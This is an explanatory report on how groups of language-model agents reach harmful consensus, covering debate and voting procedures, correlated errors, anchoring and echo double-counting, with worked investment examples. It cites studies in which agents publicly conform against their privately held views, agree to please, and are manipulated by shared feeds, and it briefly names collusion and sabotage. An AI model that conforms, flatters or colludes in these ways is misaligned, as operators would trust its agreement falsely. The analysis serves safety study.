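# How groups of AI agents agree on harmful decisions: anchoring, confidence signals and deference

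## How groups of AI agents decide, and why their agreement is trusted

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that acts or answers on its own. Its operator gives it a role and instructions, and often tools such as web search or a memory that lasts from one step to the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), guidance supported by the Australian government, describes organisations moving from single agents to several that work together. They do this partly to divide the work and partly so that agents can check each other. If one agent overlooks a flaw in an investment proposal, a second or third may notice it.

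A group of agents can also agree on a wrong or harmful choice. This is a *consensus failure* if it results from how the members influenced one another or how their answers were counted. How it can happen depends first on the decision procedure, because that determines what each agent sees before it commits to an answer.

### Procedures for deciding together

The most studied procedure is debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave it a form that later experiments still use:

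1. Each agent receives the question and answers it without seeing any other answer.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat the old one or replace it.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for a fixed number of rounds. One round is one pass through both steps.

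One of their examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The right total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent reached it at once, while the other set up the equation wrongly and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken agent corrected the number of rubies but not the emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and gave 595. That last message contains no calculation, so it would have read the same if the other agent had been wrong.

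Du and colleagues mostly had three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote among separate answers 69%, and debate 82%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, so debate's lead over voting was about as large as the margin of error. In later experiments, researchers attributed most of debate's gains to voting. Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were "agreeable", and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

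Newer models may yield to other agents less often, at least on some questions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, put 50 questions of political and social opinion to committees of two or three recent models. Members ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. But when told to seek common ground, they expressed strong agreement with the other member in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to stress-test positions. Frequent agreement in a transcript may therefore reflect the tone a designer asked for. Because opinion questions have no correct answer, these results don't show whether the debates improved anything.

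Voting can replace discussion or follow it. In simple voting, each agent names one answer and the most popular wins. In ranked voting, each agent orders the answers from best to worst. Approval voting lets it endorse as many as it likes, and cumulative voting lets it divide a fixed number of points among them. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared these four rules with three consensus rules, under which agents talk until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agree. Only the rule changed between tests. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Two-thirds of voting's lead comes from a single set of murder mysteries, so the division between reasoning and knowledge is less certain than the averages suggest. It still seems fairly safe to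 conclude that the rule alone can change what the same agents decide.

In a negotiation, the agents have different aims. For example, two agents representing different departments might exchange proposals for splitting a budget until both accept one. Their acceptance means only that each side prefers the deal to no deal, which is weaker evidence of a good decision than if each had separately judged the split to be right.

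Other groups have a chair, an agent that reads the others' answers and then decides. The search company Perplexity sells a version of this called Model Council. According to CIOL's article *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, three models answer a query at once, and a separate model reads their responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks where the three agreed. The three models never see each other's work, but the final answer depends on the separate model, and there is no vote to correct its errors.

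Finally, in a chain, each agent sees only its predecessor's output. One agent might summarise a company's accounts, a second turn the summary into a risk rating, and a third decide based on the rating. The later agents don't see anything the first leaves out. All three may endorse the result, even though only the first has read the accounts.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

People read agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article on AI advisers for executives, Engelland warns that models share blind spots but still tells readers that "when the AI advisors agree, that's your green light." The habit comes from how we treat agreement among people. The Gradient Institute, in *Scaling Sameness*, compares it to sending three engineers to check a bridge. If they separately reach the same conclusion, we take that as evidence that the conclusion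 is sound.

The mathematical case for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem for a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with a probability above one half (competence) and that, once we know which option is correct, one voter's vote doesn't help us predict another's (independence). Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

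Take five agents, each right 70% of the time. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The group is right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 percentage points more than any member. A unanimous answer looks even more reliable. All five members are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.16807 and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, so if they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.16807 / (0.16807 + 0.00243), or 98.6%.

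Now drop independence. Suppose that half the time all five agents simply share one answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same source, and that the shared answer is right 70% of the time. In the other half they answer independently as before. Each agent taken alone is exactly as good as it was. But the five are now unanimously wrong with probability

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.00243 = 0.151,

and unanimously right with probability

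0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.16807 = 0.434.

A unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.151), or about 74%.

| Five agents, each right 70% of the time | Independent | One shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| All five right | 16.8% | 43.4% |
| All five wrong | 0.24% | 15.1% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98.6% | 74.2% |

The second group agrees in 59% of cases, compared with 17% for the first, and an observer would probably think better of it for that. Adding more agents does not help much. The shared answer is wrong in 15% of all cases, so the majority cannot be right more than 85% of the time, however large the group. A unanimous verdict also becomes less reliable as the group grows, because unanimity in a large group of this kind almost always means that the agents shared an answer. With nine agents, a unanimous verdict is right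 71% of the time, and with very many this falls to 70%, the same as for a single agent.

Political theorists have long known that Condorcet's assumption of independent voters is weak. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. Language models may share errors before any of them reads another's answer, and procedures such as debate then make their answers depend on each other by design. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies at most to the first answers in a debate.

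### How correlated the errors are

Different models make the same mistakes in their first answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The pattern among accurate models is the bigger problem for the hope that better models will make better panels.

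Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested how such overlap affects voting. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five openly available models, 125 votes in all, on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. None of five ways of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. In competition mathematics, the models converged on one wrong answer in 53% of the questions that several of them got wrong. The researchers also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shared knowledge cannot explain this agreement, which the researchers attribute to shared tendencies that training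 leaves in the models.

The study has several limits, most of which the paper states. It covers only questions with two possible answers, its expert set had just 35 questions, and the models were not the strongest available. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. That title is closer to its finding, which concerns questions whose answers nobody can readily check.

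*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests Condorcet's jury theorem more directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula from survey statistics treats *k* votes whose errors have an average correlation φ as equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors had been independent.

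All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these shared answers may have been defensible, however, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth and deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators were divided.

The calculation with five agents is more extreme than what happens in real panels. Its agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, not far above Kohli's figure, but it assumes that all of the dependence comes from cases where every agent says the same thing. Real panels don't follow such a simple pattern, and the correlation between pairs does not show how often the whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this and measures the group failures directly. All 67 models tested were wrong on the same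 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. No vote among those answers could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. Seventeen problems is a small number, however, and an error in the answer key would look like a mistake by every model. The 94.8% limit also applies only to methods that pick one of the answers already given. Du and colleagues report debates in which all the agents began wrong and ended right because one of them wrote a new answer.

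Majority votes often miss many questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on roughly 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though a model in the group had the right answer. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

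*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Liu had four models from different companies solve problems separately, then used their agreement to pick among 12 candidate solutions by one model. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. It chose a correct answer whenever the candidates included one. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer in only 0.4% of cases on a larger mathematics set and 3% on graduate-level science, but in 14.3% on a broad multiple-choice test. Part of that last figure may come from how Liu collected or graded the answers, because the panel scored 46% on the test, while Chen measured one of its members at 85% on a sample of the same test.

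These results conflict less than they seem to, because models can all be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail it may disagree, and their disagreement is a warning. Each of Kohli's sentence pairs has two possible wrong labels, and the published counts imply that the judges split between them on 22 of the 51 pairs where every judge was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, models that are all wrong must give the same answer. The decisions that organisations hand to groups, such as whether to approve a loan, buy a company or carry out a request, usually come down to yes or no, so agreement offers the least protection on them.

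The usual remedy is to mix models from different makers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what this can achieve for two models that check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

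If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors fully overlap. Pairing models from different families reduces only the correlation between their errors (ρ). In a test of 15 models, with verdicts read from internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the activations, joint acceptance rose slightly. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models, and how accurate they are, matters much more than whether they come from different companies.

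### Amplified errors, group-only errors and solo baselines

A group may be no better than its members because they share the same mistakes. But determining whether the group made things worse requires knowing what the members would have done alone.

An *amplified error* is a wrong choice that some members made alone and the group then adopted. This happened on the Colombian questions where the vote overruled a correct model. Those errors came from counting votes, since the models never spoke to each other. A *group-only error* is a wrong choice that no member would have made alone. Group-only errors are more troubling for safety because testing each agent separately will not reveal them. Reid and colleagues warn about this gap when they say that a group of safe agents may still be unsafe. If every member would have made the same wrong choice alone, the discussion has changed nothing, but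 the agreement does harm by making outsiders more confident in the choice.

A *solo baseline* is the decision that one agent reaches without the group, and there are two kinds. For the own-information baseline, the experimenter gives each agent the role, instructions and facts it would have in the group, and the agent decides without contact with the others. For the full-information baseline, the experimenter gives one agent everything that any member knows.

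Suppose a group approves a bad investment that every member would have rejected on its own facts. If a single agent with all the facts also rejects it, the discussion or the vote counting caused the approval. If that agent approves it, the pooled facts were enough to mislead the model even without a group. In the reverse case, each member favours the investment on partial facts, but an agent with all the facts rejects it. The group then had the information it needed but failed to combine it. Researchers need both baselines, the members' separate decisions and the decision of one agent with all the facts, to distinguish these cases.

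Both baselines need repeated runs, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If each of five agents chooses the harmful option alone in 5% of runs, then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of groups will contain at least one agent that initially favours it. If each agent were tested alone only once and didn't choose the harmful option, those cases would look like errors that only groups make. Qian also notes that an agent may change its answer merely because someone asks again. A fair comparison therefore requires asking the solo agent as many times as the debate has rounds.

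The term consensus failure does not cover three other group problems. In a deadlock, the group reaches no decision. This happened in 59% of Kaesberg and colleagues' approval votes, where agents tended to endorse every option. In deliberate collusion, agents coordinate to pursue an aim their operators did not give them. In sabotage, a malicious agent, or an outsider who controls one, deliberately steers the group towards a bad outcome.

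## A worked investment decision that no member would make alone

The following investment decision is a constructed example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Four agents, A, B, C and D, advise a fund on whether to buy a stake in a company. If the company succeeds, the fund gains $4m. If it fails, the fund loses $6m. When the probability of success is *p*, the expected result in millions of dollars is

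4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6.

The fund breaks even when the probability of success, *p*, is 0.6, so it instructs every agent to recommend buying only if *p* is at least 0.6.

All four agents start from the same figure of 50%, the share of similar companies that succeed. Each then studies something the others don't see. A reads the order book, B the patents, C the accounts and D the supplier contracts. Their private estimates are 55%, 50%, 45% and 35%. All four are below 60%, so every agent would refuse the deal if the fund asked it alone.

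The rest of the example uses odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 55% means odds of 55/45, or 11/9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Odds make evidence easy to combine because, under Bayes' rule, each independent piece multiplies them by a factor that reflects its strength. The order book moved A's odds from 1 to 11/9, so its factor is about 1.22. D's contracts have a factor of 7/13, or about 0.54, which makes them the strongest evidence anyone holds.

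### How the agents come to buy

The agents speak in turn, as members of human investment committees often do. *Investment Committees* (Scherer, 2026) describes the standard meeting as an overview of the economy, comments from one member after another, and a summary by the chief investment officer that becomes the portfolio.

A speaks first. Its estimate is 55%, and because that is more likely than not, A confidently says "buy". The others hear the recommendation but not the estimate. Each listener assumes that every "buy" rests on the speaker's own evidence, and that this evidence is strong enough to double the odds. Doubling is a fair guess, because an agent that follows its instructions would say "buy" only at 60% (odds of 1.5) or more, and odds of 2 correspond to 67%.

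| Agent | Private odds | "Buy" heard from | Odds after listening | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | A | 1 × 2 = 2 | 67% |
| C | 9/11 | A, B | 9/11 × 2 × 2 = 3.27 | 77% |
| D | 7/13 | A, B, C | 7/13 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4.31 | 81% |
| A, on reconsidering | 11/9 | B, C, D | 11/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 9.78 | 91% |

The group buys unanimously. D, which has the worst news, ends up more confident than B or C because it speaks after them and hears more endorsements. A then takes the three endorsements as confirmation, although all three stem from its own opening remark. It now expects a profit of about $3.1m, even though no agent has learned any new facts about the company. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices over their own evidence.

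The outcome doesn't depend on exactly how much weight listeners give a "buy". If each "buy" multiplied their odds by only 1.5, B would reach exactly 60% and buy, C and D would reach about 65%, and A would end at 80%. The speaking order matters more. If D had spoken first and refused, and the others had halved their odds in response, A would have dropped to 38% and no one would have supported the purchase.

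### What the evidence supports

In a secret vote before the discussion, the members would have rejected the deal 4 to 0. The average of their four private estimates is 46%, which implies an expected loss of about $1.4m. Voting and averaging both give the right decision here, but neither combines the evidence correctly.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, set out the rule that does, which goes back to work by Robert Bordley in 1982. Call the odds that everyone starts from *O*, and call the factor for agent *i*'s private evidence *L*ᵢ. The agent's own odds are then *O*ᵢ = *O* × *L*ᵢ. Someone with all the evidence would start from *O* once and multiply by every factor:

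*O* × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ = (*O*₁ × *O*₂ × … × *O*ₙ) / *O*ⁿ⁻¹.

In words, multiply the agents' odds together, then divide by the shared starting odds once for every agent beyond the first. In the example the starting odds are 1, so the division changes nothing:

11/9 × 1 × 9/11 × 7/13 = 7/13, or 35%.

A's good news and C's bad news cancel out and B found nothing either way, so D's warning decides the matter. At 35%, the expected loss is $2.5m (10 × 0.35 − 6 = −2.5). A single agent with all four files would therefore also refuse. Agents would refuse the purchase in both solo baselines, so it is a group-only error caused by the discussion.

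The division matters whenever the starting probability isn't 50%. Suppose four agents all start from 60% and find no evidence. Each reports 60%, or odds of 1.5. Multiplying the four odds gives 5.06, or 84%, because this counts the shared starting point four times. Dividing by 1.5³ brings the answer back to 60%.

Averaging goes wrong in a different way in the investment case, where it dilutes D's warning and makes the result too high. When independent pieces of evidence agree, the average stays too close to the starting estimate. Two agents that start from 50% and each reach 70% on independent evidence should together conclude 84%, because their odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44), but their average is still 70%. If both agents read the same file, however, 70% is right and 84% counts the file twice. The estimates are identical in both cases, so choosing the right method requires knowing what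 evidence they came from.

Chu and Shen's rule also requires the private evidence to be independent once we know whether the company will succeed or fail. They tested the rule with small open models on problems with exact answers. When three agents each read a separate sensor that was right 70% of the time, pooling their stated probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and a second knew the product's specifications. Pooling their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a program forwarded the facts themselves to one model, the model was right in all 60.

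The reason is clearest when the order and the product each have one of two equally likely connector types, and one agent sees only the order's type while the other sees only the product's. Each agent honestly reports a 50% chance of a match, so the pooled answer is also 50%, even though comparing the two types would have shown whether they match.

### Overstated confidence and echoes

Two errors led to the purchase. A made 55% sound like a firm recommendation, and the listeners counted repetitions of A's view as new evidence. Removing one error at a time shows how much each contributes.

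Suppose first that A still overstates its view, but the listeners realise that later endorsements just repeat it, so they double their odds only once. B reaches 67% and C reaches 62%. D's odds rise to 7/13 × 2 = 1.08, or 52%, and it refuses. A hears only its own opinion repeated, so it has no reason to move from 55%. The deal fails if the fund requires unanimity, but under simple majority rule it would still pass by 3 to 1 if A stood by its original "buy".

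Suppose A honestly reports 55%, but the listeners still treat everything they hear as independent evidence. B multiplies its odds of 1 by A's 11/9, gets 55% and refuses, so there is no "buy" for anyone to repeat.

This protection can fail if the agents keep exchanging percentages. Suppose they keep speaking in turn, and each multiplies its private odds by the latest odds stated by every other agent that has spoken. In the first round they state 55%, 55%, 55% and 50%. In the second they state 64%, 68%, 76% and 87%, and all four recommend buying. Double counting is therefore enough to produce the bad purchase, though in this example it takes two rounds, while A's overstatement took one.

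### Whether models count echoes as evidence

The example assumes that listeners mistake echoes for evidence, which is difficult in principle to avoid. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has examined the accounts, another has bank payment data and the third has interviewed suppliers. In the second, all three have written different arguments from the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that looks only at the reports can reliably tell such groups apart. C faces this problem when it hears "buy" from A and B. If both had found their own evidence of the assumed strength, C would have been right to move to 77%.

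Treating reports on the same evidence as independent causes larger errors as the number of reports grows. Bara had a language model extract figures from synthetic documents, then combined its reports with a formula that treated them as independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the formula narrowed the ranges as if each report added new evidence.

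When the prompt explains how reports depend on each other, the best models can weigh them almost perfectly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the errors within a source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and only one if the correlation is complete. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly these weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model run with reasoning off, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. Starting from 50%, that raises the estimate to about 86%, when the reports justify only 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little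 weight and often stayed close to the starting probability.

Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when a source's reports were fully dependent. When the errors were unrelated, the same instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate because they ignored good evidence.

Agents in a discussion rarely get such a precise description of who relied on whom. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words. The number of problems on which Opus matched the exact answer fell from all 998 in this set to 319, and Sol's fell from 998 to 435. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since the exact answer used numbers that the models no longer had.

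Smaller models may treat copies of one report as additional evidence, even when the prompt says the copies share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so they had almost nothing to go on except the news reports in the prompt. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. A note that all the copies came from one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three copies, but none when the prompt included the note.

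The same experiment shows that doubling the odds for every endorsement is too simple a model of real behaviour. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, fewer than with three copies. The source of the copies also mattered, since Llama accepted none of the claims when all three came from one outlet.

Newer models don't reliably pay more attention to whether reports are independent. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) had 13 models choose between conflicting accounts and varied whether the supporting reports rested on independent evidence. The change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied on the sources' track records instead, and reversed its choice whenever the researchers swapped them. These disputes had no single correct answer, so a small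 shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but an operator can't assume that a capable model will discount reports that repeat the same evidence.

These experiments all gave reports to a single model, so they test the listener's side of the example but not a live discussion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) comes closer to testing a group. Its agents shared an information feed and accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting. Review by a judge that could see the original material did not bring the rate below half.

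### The discursive dilemma

A group can also buy an investment that every member would reject, even when no agent influences another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyses this problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, with an example about employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A second constructed investment case follows the same pattern.

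A fund's rules allow a purchase only if the market is growing, the product works and the price is fair. Agents E, F and G assess all three conditions separately, and each doubts a different one.

| Agent | Market growing? | Product works? | Price fair? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| G | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

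Every agent applies the rules correctly and rejects the purchase. But if a program counts the votes on each condition separately and buys when all three pass, the fund makes the purchase. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach, and voting on the purchase itself the conclusion-driven approach. A secret ballot on the conditions would give the same result, because the agents didn't speak to each other or change their minds.

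A simple calculation shows why this purchase is a bad one. Suppose that each condition initially has a 50% chance of holding, that each agent is right about each condition 70% of the time, and that the conditions and the agents' errors are independent. One "yes" and one "no" cancel, so a 2-to-1 vote counts as a single "yes" and makes the condition 70% likely. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.7³, or 34%. If the company succeeds only when they all hold, and the stakes are the same as before, the expected loss is about $2.6m. Majority voting turned each 70% probability into a "yes", much as A had turned 55% into "buy".

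Under the same assumptions, voting on the conditions approves more good investments than voting on the conclusion, but also more bad ones. When all three conditions hold, voting on the conditions approves the purchase 48% of the time and voting on the conclusion 27%. When exactly one condition fails, voting on the conditions wrongly approves the purchase 13% of the time and voting on the conclusion 6%. The better method therefore depends on how common good investments are and how much each kind of mistake costs.

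List and Pettit proved that changing the majority threshold, or inventing a cleverer formula of the same general kind, cannot remove the problem. They consider procedures that meet three requirements:

- The procedure accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every question alike and settles each one solely by the votes on that question.

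No such procedure can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its own answers. The group has to give up one of these guarantees or relax a condition on the procedure. The premise-driven approach does not treat all the questions alike, since it ignores the votes on the purchase. If a chair has the final say, members' votes no longer count equally.

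A third option is to let some questions go unanswered. List and Pettit cite a result that a group's answers stay consistent if each answer needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, where *k* is the number of questions. The investment case has four questions, so the threshold is more than three quarters, which for three agents means all of them. None of the conditions would then pass, but the unanimous "no" to the purchase would stand. A group with such a high threshold will often reach no verdict, though this may be acceptable for a fund that can decline to buy.

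### The Abilene paradox

The best-known story of a group doing what none of its members wants is in *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974). On a 104-degree afternoon in Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner in a car without air conditioning, and everyone agreed. After the miserable trip, they discovered that all four of them would have preferred to stay at home, including the father-in-law, who had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

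Harvey's business example is closer to the investment case. The president, the vice-president for research and the research manager of a company called Ozyx each told a consultant privately that an expensive research project would fail. Each had hidden this from the other two, partly because the others seemed so committed to the project. In the budget meeting they praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year, and the company later missed a payroll.

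These executives never changed their minds, but agents A to D did, and by the end of the agents' discussion all four estimates were above 60%. A secret ballot after the meeting would therefore have stopped the Ozyx project, but the agents would still have voted 4 to 0 for their purchase. To catch the agents' error, the fund would have had to collect their estimates before A spoke.

Language-model agents can reproduce the Ozyx pattern. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put 20 agents in each discussion and had 16 of them privately oppose the prevailing view. Across eight models, agents conformed in public at rates of 64% to 94%. Because the researchers assigned the private opinions, the experiment shows that agents will speak against a view they were given. Abandoning a conclusion they reached by examining evidence may be different. Harvey attributed the executives' silence at Ozyx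 to fear of the consequences of speaking up, such as losing their jobs. That explanation doesn't carry over easily to a language model, even where the transcript looks the same.

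## Anchoring on the first opinions stated

In the investment case, A decided the outcome by speaking first. This is *anchoring*, the influence of an early opinion or number on everything said after it. Among language-model agents, an early statement appears word for word in every later speaker's prompt. It also affects what the group talks about. If A recommends buying because the order book is full, B will probably discuss demand, and nobody may ever mention the supplier contracts. The recommendation then becomes the default, which stands unless another agent argues against it.

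In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly agents' messages influence other agents. Three copies of one model debated each question for three rounds, revising their answers simultaneously. In a control condition called reflection, the agents reconsidered the question equally often without seeing each other's answers. The experiment used 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

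The researchers then looked at the cases where an agent had changed its answer. They stopped the agent after it had read the messages but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer at once. In debate, Qwen already gave its eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% in reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. So an agent that changes its mind in a debate has often settled on the new answer before it writes out its reasons.

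Other agents' reasoning had more influence than their conclusions. For Qwen, reasoning alone shifted the log-odds of switching about twice as much as a final answer alone. An early speaker who gives arguments may therefore have more influence than one who only states a choice, although the experiment did not test speaking order.

### Speaking in turn or answering together

Agents that answer simultaneously, as in Du and colleagues' procedure, each commit to an answer before reading any others. If five agents speak in turn instead, only the first opinion is independent.

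An agent may also be better able to resist the first opinions stated if it has already given its own answer. Batra and colleagues showed models the same texts but swapped the labels marking which one was the model's own earlier answer. Models favoured whichever text was labelled as their own, and this effect was about 40 times as large as the effect of moving the text within the prompt. An agent that speaks third and has not yet answered has no earlier answer of its own to favour.

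Few experiments vary speaking order directly. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) did so with teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority of their last answers decided the result. Across ten pairings of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers changed only whether the stronger agent spoke before or after the other two. The stronger agent won far fewer disagreements when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the team was less accurate. Instructing the stronger agent to be less agreeable recovered some of the lost influence and accuracy.

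This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of order. A stronger agent that speaks last sees two answers from copies of the same model, and the second copy has already read the first one's answer. The team's result may therefore reflect both the early answer and the pressure of being outnumbered. Xu and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence, so a simple preference for whatever comes first is an unlikely explanation. The first speaker's advantage seems to come from how the others build on its answer.

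The first speaker's advantage does not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. In the early rounds, every agent's attitudes leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had largely disappeared by the concluding remarks, possibly because the two partisan agents had assigned identities to return to, which agents solving a multiple-choice question lack.

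### Information cascades

An early opinion can determine a group's decision even if every member reasons perfectly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with 100 people who choose one after another between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out their own, so they choose A because of the 51% odds. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing about the second person's tip from that choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them, and all 100 choose A.

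*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses a similar model that fits investment decisions well. The investment is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and it is worth buying if the evidence makes it more likely to be good. Each agent has an independent private signal that is right 70% of the time. Agents choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

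Suppose the first two agents buy and the third has an unfavourable signal.

1. The first agent had only its own signal to go on, so that signal was favourable. This multiplies the odds that the investment is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.
2. The second agent's purchase is weaker evidence. It would buy with a favourable signal, but half the time it would also buy with an unfavourable one, because the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. After a first purchase, it therefore buys a good investment with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The factor is 0.85/0.65, or 1.31.
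3. The third agent's own signal multiplies the odds by 3/7.

The starting odds are 1, so the third agent's odds are

7/3 × 0.85/0.65 × 3/7 = 1.31, or 57%.

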